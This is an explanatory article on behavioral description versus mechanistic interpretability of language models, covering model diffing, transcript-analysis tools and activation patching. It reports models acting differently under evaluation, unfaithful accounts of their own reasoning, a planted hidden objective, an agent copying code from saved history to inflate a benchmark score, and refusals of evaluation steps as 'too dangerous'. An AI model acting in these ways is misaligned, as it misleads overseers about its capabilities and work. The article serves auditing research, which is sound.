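# Describing what an AI model does versus explaining how it computes it

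## What a model does and how it computes it

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers train it on a great deal of text instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting program works well, but its developers do not understand it in detail. People who want to know what a model will do, or whether it is safe to use, can describe its behavior (for example, "it declines to give drug doses unless the user claims to be a nurse") or try to explain the internal computation that produces that behavior. AI safety researchers rely on both and disagree about how much the explanation adds to the description. They disagree most about models that behave well only during testing, because a description of such a model's behavior could be accurate for the tests and wrong everywhere else.

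### The parts of a language model

Seen from outside, a language model is a function. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines it as a neural network that takes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability distribution over the possible next ones. Given a text x₁, …, xₙ, the model returns P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), with one probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate a sentence, separate software draws a token from that distribution (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can get different answers, so a careful description of a model's behavior often states how frequently it does something.

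The model computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The text enters as lists of numbers, one per word position, and each layer in a stack computes new lists from the ones it receives. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. What a layer does to its input depends on the model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that describe the connections in the network. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The weights start out random. During training, the model guesses the next word of a passage and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, a process repeated trillions of times. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on more selective material, turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines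 others.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is output, sampled token by token like the answer itself, so an investigator who reports what it contains is describing the model's behavior rather than explaining how the model computes that behavior.

A developer can print out every weight and activation, but the numbers have to be interpreted. Quanta Magazine compares having them to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, and adds that they are not an explanation and give little help in predicting the response to a new prompt.

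### Two kinds of account

A behavioral description is a claim in ordinary language about a model's outputs, or how they vary with its inputs, that does not cover the internal computation. A mechanistic account is a claim about which internal parts of a model compute what, and how they interact to produce the output.

Philosophers of science draw much the same distinction for cells, brains and gases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for it. A "phenomenal model" covers the inputs, the outputs and whatever modulates them, but omits the internal causal structure. To go beyond a phenomenal model, a scientist needs variables that correspond to components of the real system, and dependencies among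 those variables that correspond to causal relations among the components. The account can omit most of the detail, but if it omits all of it, it is like saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic virtue. "The model refused because it is cautious" has the same problem unless "cautious" refers to something in the network.

### Two programs that add

Take two programs that add whole numbers below 100. The table program stores a grid with a row and a column for every number from 0 to 99. To add 36 and 59 it goes to row 36, column 59, and prints the 95 it finds there. The carrying program works as children do on paper: 6 + 9 is 15, write 5, carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. If a₁ and a₀ are the tens and units digits of one number and b₁ and b₀ those of the other, it computes

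- the carry c, which is 1 if a₀ + b₀ ≥ 10 and 0 otherwise
- the last digit u = a₀ + b₀ − 10c
- the answer 10(a₁ + b₁ + c) + u.

Both programs give the correct answer for all 10,000 pairs, so their lists of inputs and outputs are identical. A behavioral description, such as "swapping the numbers makes no difference" or "the answer never exceeds 198", concerns only that list, so any behavioral description true of one program is true of the other. Testing their answers within this range can't reveal which program is running. Timing them might, and psychologists use reaction times in this way, but a language model's output is a distribution over tokens and does not include the time it took.

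The accounts of how the two programs work still differ, and the difference matters as soon as something changes. Erasing one cell of the table makes one sum fail, while disabling the carry makes 4,500 sums fail, all those whose last digits add up to ten or more. Given 136 + 59, the carrying program gets 195 if it repeats its step for each further digit, but the table has no row for 136. Somebody who knew only the programs' behavior below 100 would have no grounds to predict either result.

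Suppose someone changes the table so that 36 + 59 comes out as 96. A tester who tries 100 different pairs at random has a 1% chance of hitting the bad one. Reading the table would expose the error but save no work, because there are as many cells to check as pairs to test. Producing the same error in the carrying program takes an extra line for the special case, which is easy to spot because the program has only a few lines. How much an investigator gains by looking inside a program therefore depends on whether its structure is more compact than the list of behaviors it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that tries to find such structure in neural networks, describes it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalize to new cases because many cases share the same computation. If that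 is right, language models should resemble the carrying program more than the table, at least where they generalize well.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly, partly using something like a small memorized table in which a 6 and a 9 give a final 5. The two results then combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had carried the 1, which is how people add but not how the model had computed the sum. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic separately.

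Other networks add in other ways. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to use Fourier transforms for addition on a clock face, where the count restarts after reaching a fixed number. Researchers recognized this method only in retrospect. IAIFI, an institute for AI and fundamental physics, summarizes work which found that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. These findings do not necessarily conflict. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network may have several good decompositions into parts, each suited to a different purpose. However, none of these findings could have been inferred from correct answers alone.

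### Marr's three levels

The computational neuroscientist David Marr (1982) made a related point using an adding machine, the supermarket cash register. His scheme for sorting explanations of anything that processes information is still the usual one.

The top level describes what the device does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions mathematically define addition, so addition is the right operation. The middle level describes the notation the device uses for numbers and the algorithm it follows. The bottom level describes the physical machinery. A child using a pencil may follow the same algorithm as an electronic cash register,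 and Marr mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe by the standard method. The table program and the carrying program are the same at the top level but differ at the middle one.

Marr's top level covers both what a device does and why it does it, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) insist in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. Finding out why requires looking outside the device, at its surroundings and its task. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, equates its behavioral level with Marr's top level. This seems only half right, because a behavioral description that lists inputs and outputs leaves out the why.

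Researchers can partly explain why a language model behaves as it does, because developers choose its training objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A system trained to predict likely text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in writing. These percentages describe the model's behavior, and the training objective gives a reason to expect them without reference to layers or weights.

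Mechanistic accounts belong at a lower level, though researchers disagree about which one. Ku and colleagues assign circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a particular task, to the bottom level, as the counterpart of neural wiring. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) assigns the study of a trained network's representations and algorithms to the middle level. Much of the disagreement depends on whether artificial neurons count as hardware or as software running on a chip, and Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur the boundary. Either way, a mechanistic account needs information from both levels. "The model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit" is a claim about an algorithm. It becomes a mechanistic account once someone identifies the parts of the network that do each job and shows how they interact.

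### What an investigator can reach and what an investigator can claim

"Behavioral" and "mechanistic" describe the kind of claim an investigator makes about a model, while "black-box" and "white-box" describe the investigator's access to it. People often conflate "behavioral" with "black-box" and "mechanistic" with "white-box", but investigators make both kinds of claim with both kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyze the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and the freedom to change them or to fine-tune the model. Some access falls in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each sampled token. An investigator may also get access to training data and internal documents, which the paper calls outside-the-box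 access.

*Black-box access, a claim about what.* The letter-counting result needs nothing more than a chat window.

Experiments with only black-box access to a model can support claims about how it computes. Ku and colleagues discuss models that take images as well as text. These models find an object easily when one feature sets it apart. When only a combination of features does, as with one red circle among red squares and blue circles, they get worse as the number of other objects grows. They also mix up features between objects, and do so more when the objects have more in common. One would expect these errors from a system that handles many items at once using shared features, so the experimenters infer something about the algorithm. Marr had argued in the same way. He observed that different algorithms fail in different ways at the limits of their performance, and it was mainly experiments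 on human perception that persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for seeing depth. Such an inference narrows the range of possible mechanisms, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains for the study of minds generally, but it does not locate any part of the mechanism.

Input experiments can also support limited causal claims, though these are still behavioral descriptions. If an investigator changes one phrase in a prompt, keeps the rest fixed and finds that the answers shift, the phrase made the difference. This is a causal claim like "smoking causes lung cancer", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as explanatory even when nobody describes the mechanism in between.

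White-box access can yield claims about what a model represents or does without explaining how it computes its behavior. Researchers have found patterns in activations that track whether a statement is true, or where in the world a place lies. Ku and colleagues caution that finding such a pattern does not establish that the model uses it to produce its behavior. The finding shows that information is present at some point in the network, but it does not describe a mechanism. The same is true of most results from tools that turn activations into sentences. An attacker who uses the weights to search for a harmful input may likewise learn only that a certain string of characters makes the model comply, which is a description of behavior.

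When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude answers Austin. Using white-box access, Anthropic found an internal representation of Texas active on the way to the answer. Replacing it with the representation of California changed the answer to Sacramento. The replacement supports a claim about how Claude computes the answer, because it shows that the intermediate step contributes to the output.

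Williams and colleagues call the opposition between mechanistic and behavioral approaches misleading at best, because researchers test mechanisms by intervening on components and watching the behavior, and because they learn from behavior what needs explaining. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defends prompting as a behavioral science of models that is in no way inferior to looking inside them. Both papers seem correct about methods, but the two kinds of claim still differ, since the table program and the carrying program work differently whatever combination of tests and inspection someone used to find that out.

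Researchers disagree about how far black-box access is enough for an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need it at a minimum, partly because the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are far too many possible inputs to try, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The guarantee also depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Some models can now tell the two apart and change their behavior, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

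### Three uses in safety work

Safety researchers want accounts of models for at least three purposes, and the purposes make different demands.

To predict failures, an account has to be right about inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. But prediction may not require knowing the mechanism. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, and a regularity in a model's behavior may work just as well for as long as it holds. It is hard to know when the regularity will stop holding, as with the table program at 136.

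Auditing for hidden objectives means looking for an aim that a model acquired in training but that its ordinary outputs do not show. The auditor usually does not know what to look for, so the account has to reveal something unexpected and distinguish between two models that have behaved alike on every test so far. To test whether a method can do this, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. Anthropic made one by training a variant of Claude to cater to the biases of reward models, the models that score outputs during training. The variant tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the company's interpretability tools detected internal features related to it.

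Detecting deception concerns a particular answer. A false answer is not a lie if the model has the facts wrong, so a detector needs evidence that the model represents the matter one way and states it another. Someone could in principle establish this about the model's internal state without tracing how the answer came about. It is unclear whether present models have the states that lying requires, and Williams and colleagues list this among the questions to settle before anyone can say what a detector detects. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) is more confident. It calls interpretability a unique defense against models that appear aligned in training and pursue other goals later, but it is a position paper and offers no experiment of its own to support this.

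When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute, Claude sometimes claimed in its written reasoning to have run a calculation. Anthropic researchers found no sign of this calculation inside the model. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so finding no trace of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one would have been.

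## Describing behavior in natural language

Establishing a claim such as "the new model gives shorter answers than the old one" is tedious, because someone has to read enough answers to notice the pattern and then enough new ones to check whether it holds. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to do this reading. In most of the resulting tools, one model proposes sentences that might describe the texts, and another checks each sentence against more texts than the first model saw.

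### Sentences that sort pairs of texts

The design comes from work on comparing any two collections of text, such as last year's tweets and this year's. At UC Berkeley, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, treated a description as a rule for sorting pairs. Draw a text x₁ at random from collection 1 and a text x₀ from collection 0. A hypothesis h is a short phrase such as "is longer" or "is military-related", and h(x₁, x₀) is 1 if people consider x₁ the better fit for the phrase and 0 otherwise. The score of the hypothesis, its classification accuracy, is the average over all such pairs:

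CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

A phrase that picks out the text from collection 1 in 80 pairs out of 100 has a CA of 0.8.

The researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how one group compares with the other. They chose texts that a separate classifier found easy to tell apart, and repeated the step with different texts until they had 60 candidate phrases. GPT-3 could read only a few texts at a time, so many candidates described those ten texts but few others. A smaller question-answering model, the verifier, then tested every candidate on 400 random pairs of texts. It answered twice for each pair, once with the texts in each order, and the pair counted as one half if the two answers together favored neither text. An irrelevant phrase therefore scores about 0.5. The system kept the five highest-scoring phrases.

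The team tested this on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described how the two classes differ. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 alone produced the same or a similar description on 7% of the tasks. With fine-tuning and the verifier it reached 61%, and the 175-billion-parameter version reached 76%.

On some tasks the system's description was better than the human one. Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, and the paper that introduced SUBJ confirms this. On a dataset of spam messages, the system reported that spam contains more links. This led the researchers to predict that a classifier trained on that dataset would treat links as a sign of spam. They tested it on ten of their own work messages, each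 with a link. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but none of them after the researchers removed the links.

### Adding a goal

Two large collections differ in hundreds of ways, most of them of no interest to whoever is asking. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, gave the proposer a statement of what the user wants to know, such as "compare the side effects of drug A and drug B". They called the task D5. A hypothesis in D5 is a claim about a single text, and T(h, x) is how certain readers are, from 0 to 1, that claim h is true of text x. The score, which they call validity, is the difference between the two collections:

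V(h) = E[T(h, x) for x in A] − E[T(h, x) for x in B]

Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary, for example, mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself, with a V of 0.16.

For a test with known answers, the team generated 300 pairs of collections that differed in a way relevant to the goal and also in a more obvious, irrelevant way. If the goal was to compare topics, for example, one collection might be mostly about sports and all in English, and the other mostly about art and all in French. GPT-4 found the relevant difference 27% of the time when it had the goal and a model to check its proposals, 15% without the goal, and 8% with the goal but no checking. These results date from 2023, and newer models would presumably do better.

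The team also assembled 675 realistic problems from business, politics, health and other fields. Stating the goal raised the share of clearly relevant proposals from 52% to 79%. For the discoveries that people checked, model and human estimates of validity had a rank correlation of 71%, so the automatic score is useful but not fully reliable.

The models in both papers are now outdated, but one of the papers' warnings still applies to all later work. A description can be valid in the sense of V and still suggest the wrong reason for a difference. When the D5 system compared descriptions of happy moments, it found that women mention children or family more often than men. Zhong and colleagues point out that women may mention people of all kinds more often.

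### From collections of text to whole models

Some of the D5 problems compare the outputs of two language models. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built a system, *VibeCheck*, to make such comparisons. They call a trait on which two models' answers differ a "vibe" and express it as a scale, for example from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes scales. Two cheaper models then judge which answer is higher on each scale, and judge again with the answers swapped, because such judges tend to favor an answer for its position. The system drops any scale on which the judges barely agree or the models barely differ. Finally, it trains a simple classifier to predict from the scores which model wrote which answer, and prompts GPT-4o for new scales that would distinguish the answers in the pairs the classifier gets wrong.

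VibeCheck looked for traits that distinguish models' answers, using conversations in which users had compared Meta's Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier, used more bold and italic type, and commented less on ethics. The traits VibeCheck found identified which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy and predicted the user's preference with 61% accuracy. A ready-made list of ten common traits was less accurate at identifying the model (72%) but about as accurate at predicting preference.

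A comparison with human readers is more worrying for safety work. In an earlier project, 200 people compared GPT-3.5's answers with human-written ones and identified ten differences. VibeCheck found eight of them. It missed that GPT keeps strictly to the literal question and that it may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, GPT-4o, which is itself a GPT model and shares these weaknesses. If they are right, a model is a poor choice for describing faults it shares with the model it is describing.

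### Frequency and accuracy

Finding systematic differences between two models is now called model diffing. In February 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues published a pipeline that builds on VibeCheck, along with a better way to score its results (*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*). They gave both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The pipeline then takes four steps.

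1. For each prompt, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the two responses and lists how they differ.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same topic, and groups similar differences into clusters.
3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and counts. The model to which most of the differences in a cluster belong becomes the subject of the hypothesis, and the program discards the cluster if that majority is below 65%.

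To see whether a hypothesis holds up, a judge model reads responses to 500 further prompts that played no part in these steps. The judge does not know which model the hypothesis is about. For each prompt it decides which response fits better, or that neither does. Write J = 1 if it picks the model that the hypothesis names, J = −1 if it picks the other one, and J = 0 if the behavior is absent. For a hypothesis h and n prompts, with tᵢ standing for prompt i and its two responses,

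frequency f(h) = (number of i with J(h, tᵢ) ≠ 0) / n

accuracy acc(h) = (number of i with J(h, tᵢ) = 1) / (number of i with J(h, tᵢ) ≠ 0)

Suppose a hypothesis applies to 17 of the 500 prompts and the judge picks the expected model all 17 times. The hypothesis then has a frequency of 17/500 = 3.4% and an accuracy of 17/17 = 100%. Random guessing would have an expected accuracy of 50%, and would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 attempts. So the behavior is rare, but the difference between the models is almost certainly real.

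Earlier work had merged how often a behavior appears, f(h), with how accurately it points to the right model, acc(h). Kempf and colleagues show that a comparable single score equals f(h) × (2 × acc(h) − 1). A behavior that appears in 10% of cases and always in the expected model scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A behavior that appears in every case but points to the right model only 55% of the time also scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. This makes the merged score particularly unhelpful to auditors, who often care most about rare, clear-cut behaviors.

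### Three comparisons

The 17 prompts come from a study in which Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training is known to make a model misbehave on other subjects too. The hypothesis with 100% accuracy and 3.4% frequency was that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The pipeline also reported that the fine-tuned model's answers are much shorter, and a count confirmed this, with an average of 68 tokens against 496 for the original. Brevity has a merged score of 0.73 and harmful advice 0.034, so anyone who sorted the findings by that score would see answer length well before harmful advice.

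The next comparison, between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview, had no known answer because Google had not documented how their styles differ. According to the pipeline, the preview uses more tables and headings, while the stable version writes more continuous, narrative answers. A simple text search found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, which is fairly close to the judge's figure of 11.4% for the frequency of the table hypothesis. Most of the other hypotheses were weaker. Their average accuracy was 63%, compared with more than 87% for hypotheses about the two fine-tuned models in the study, probably because two releases of one product differ less, or less consistently.

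The pipeline failed in the last comparison. Researchers had fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9b-it to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. The pipeline's hypotheses were instead about shorter answers, repetition and false information.

| Comparison | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky financial advice | Fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
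| | Fine-tuned model answers much more briefly | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| | Fine-tuned model makes up or misstates facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview | Preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| | Preview uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| Gemma, hidden assumption that the user is female | Fine-tuned model answers more briefly | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| | Fine-tuned model repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
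| | Fine-tuned model states false information with confidence | 72.0% | 26.5% |

Everything the pipeline reported about Gemma seems to be true, but these findings are side effects of the fine-tuning, and an auditor could not have learned from the results that the main finding was missing. Frequency and accuracy are measures of the hypotheses a method produces, and there is no corresponding measure for the ones it misses.

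To find out what had gone wrong, Kempf and colleagues asked the fine-tuned Gemma what to wear to a wedding. It assumed the user was a woman, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were ones that might bring out this assumption. The researchers drew 200 more responses from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, and the rate was no higher for the fine-tuned model than for the original. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The hidden assumption hardly affected the text, at least on prompts like these, so a more careful reader of the same responses would have found little more.

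### A second model as the reader

Kempf and colleagues also ran every comparison with a competing method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a model's activations down into labeled features. Researchers normally use such tools to look inside the model under study, but this method, from Jiang, Sun and colleagues' *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), applies one to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. The reader model processes the finished responses, and the method records which of the roughly 61,500 labeled features become active. If a feature for, say, legal language is active on many more of model A's responses than of model B's, it becomes a candidate difference. A language model then rewrites the strongest candidates as hypotheses.

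The method uses activations from the reader model and does not examine the internals of the models being compared, so it works on Gemini and other models whose weights are secret. For the same reason, Kempf and colleagues' paper compares two ways of describing behavior, and a better result for either would not show how useful mechanistic accounts are.

Jiang and colleagues had reported that their method finds bigger differences than language models do, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. The method lost most of this advantage in quality when compared with the improved pipeline. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency but found different things. The language model wrote that the Gemini preview organizes information in tables, while the reader's features identified the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. The reader method missed that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers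 were short, and the language model did not state directly that the Gemini preview uses more mathematical notation. Neither found Gemma's assumption about the user. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it, but they did not try this.

Some providers release the probabilities their models assign to each token. Comparing these probabilities shows where two models' predictions about how a text continues differ most. A comparison of two Gemini versions found differences in things like whether a formula begins with one dollar sign or two.

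Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, once without any special instruction and once with a note that it was being evaluated. With the note, the share of responses with structured thinking rose by 19 percentage points, and the share with formal definitions in an academic tone rose by 18 points. Automatic description can therefore detect a reaction to being tested, as long as the investigator can produce both conditions. This is much harder if the model works out for itself which situation is a test, because the investigator then has no responses from the untested condition to compare.

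### Prompts, samples and judges

The Gemma result shows how much a description depends on the prompts behind it. A newer pipeline, presented in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), provides a cleaner demonstration. It compares a model before and after it is modified. The pipeline groups prompts by topic, has a language model propose one difference per group, and tests each proposal on other prompts from the group, using a judge that is not told which model wrote each response. Because some hypotheses will pass by luck when many are tested, the threshold is set so that no more than about 5% of the accepted ones should be false.

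In a trial with known answers, researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The pipeline identified the persona in every run, even though the prompts it used were about other personas. The persona was easier to detect than Gemma's assumption, because an instruction to play a character affects nearly every response.

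Pope and colleagues then examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, the pipeline proposed 135 differences and none passed, so an auditor using only those prompts would have reported no side effects. On prompts that ask the model to complete sentences about people and other named subjects, about 10 out of 50 passed. The modified model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, though the effect was mild.

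Free-form responses can also reveal changes that narrower tests miss. After ten small edits to the facts stored in a Llama 3 model, a standard personality test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. When the model could write at length, it kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the Albanian capital.

Trying more prompts helps, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes that small changes in wording can greatly change a response, so a rigorous auditor has to try many variants of each prompt. It proposes fine-tuning 3–25% of the model's parameters on a behavior instead, which separates models that already tend toward the behavior from models that don't. But the auditor has to suspect the behavior first,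 and automatic description was meant to identify which behaviors to look for.

Chance also matters, because models sample their responses. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who found single outputs misleading for this reason. One complained that an output from model A could just as well have come from model B. Kempf and colleagues drew one response per model for each prompt. This is enough to detect a trait that appears in most answers, since averaging over hundreds of prompts evens out chance variation, but not enough for one that appears only occasionally on a few prompts. When asked for a travel guide to Morocco, the fine-tuned Gemma assumed a female reader in 30% of its responses, so a single response would miss this 70% of the time.

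The judge model is another source of error. Two of Gemma's responses about packing for Morocco advised modest dress, "especially for women". The judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Two judge models also gave different answers about whether the original or the fine-tuned Gemma made this assumption more often on English prompts. Blind tests and random ordering remove some kinds of bias, but they don't determine what counts as an instance of the behavior. Kempf and colleagues therefore want people to verify any important finding by hand, and they don't think these methods have been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on their own.

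### Summarizing what agents did

The texts discussed so far have been answers to single prompts. Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser, produce far more text. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts Docent*, an overview of a tool from the research lab Transluce. At that length, few people will read a thousand transcripts.

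In Docent, a model applies the same question to every transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the answers by cause, as Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, Docent's report cites the runs behind each claim so that readers can check it. People disagree about what counts as sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear), so a question about it needs careful wording. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Docent, describes how the tool turns a loose description of such a behavior into a detailed rubric.

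Government evaluators work in a similar way. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "scanners" to turn the free text of its transcripts into data for statistical analysis. It built an open-source framework for this, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs, and NIST, the US standards agency, has contributed to a joint paper on the method. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a model that did unexpectedly badly on a hacking exercise. In several of the low-scoring transcripts, the agent had declined to take key steps, often because they were "too dangerous". Judged by its score alone, the model would have seemed to lack the skill, and a keyword search would have missed some of the refusals because they contained none of the words one would search for.

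A scanner finds only what someone has thought to ask about, so other tools try to generate the questions. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to summarize batches of game transcripts from a training run, then propose 10 to 20 hypotheses about how the agent's behavior differs or changes during the run. In *Insights Generator* (2026), "scout" agents read samples of transcripts, typically 50 to 200, and suggest patterns for other agents to test. The scouts also look for steps that an agent should have taken but didn't. A search can't match missing text, so a scout predicts what the agent would have written if it had taken the step, searches for that, and compares the transcripts that contain it with those that don't.

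Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, leave the verdict to people and use models only to decide where people should look. Their tool cuts transcripts into single actions, summarizes each one in general terms, and places the summaries on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together. It then colors the map by how much more common an action is in one group of transcripts than in the others. At a point p, the value for group g is

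Δ(p) = (density of group g at p) − (average density of the other groups at p)

A reviewer clicks on the areas with high values and reads a few of the actions there.

On Commit0, a programming benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project, the map showed a cluster unique to the model MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was finding the original code in the project's saved history and copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost more than 12 points each. In tests on this and two other benchmarks, a reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order reached the first real case of misconduct within about four actions on average. Reading in random order took 6 to 23 times as long.

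The researchers also tried using a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge a similar exploit on another benchmark. It classified an agent's use of the history as a routine step, and flagged the problem only after it was given a report describing the exploit. Hodoscope avoids this difficulty because it needs no definition of misconduct, but it does need groups that behave differently. If every model on Commit0 had copied from the history equally often, the differences in density would have been close to zero and the map would have shown nothing unusual.

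## Explaining the computation step by step

The fine-tuned Gemma's assumption about its user barely affected its answers. An investigator with white-box access can instead study the computation that produces the answers. To explain it mechanistically, the investigator has to divide the network into parts, work out what each part computes and how the parts interact, and intervene on the parts to show that the output depends on them.

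Sharkey and colleagues describe this work as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test it. If the hypothesis fails, they revise it or the decomposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that a list of labeled parts is not enough. Labels describe activations in isolation, while much of a model's behavior comes from components that work together across layers.

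### Ablation and patching on one prompt

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each word position, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The MLP is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

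Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They wanted to know how it completes sentences like this one:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

The model predicts "Mary". The researchers measured the gap between the right name and the wrong one with the logit difference D, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John" is e^D. D averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts of this kind, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the prompts.

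Suppose an investigator suspects that one attention head matters here. They can test this by ablation, which means switching the head off and measuring D again. The crude way is to set the head's output to zero, but later parts of the network may rely on that output being near its usual level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar prompts that contain three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The average preserves what these prompts share, including the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is.

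Activation patching uses a specific replacement instead of an average. The investigator runs the model on the Alice prompt, saves the head's output, and then runs the Mary prompt with the saved output inserted. If D falls sharply, the answer depended on something that this head computed from the names. A head can affect the answer directly or through later heads, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which inserts the saved output along only one route, such as the route from the head straight to the final scores.

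### The circuit in GPT-2 small

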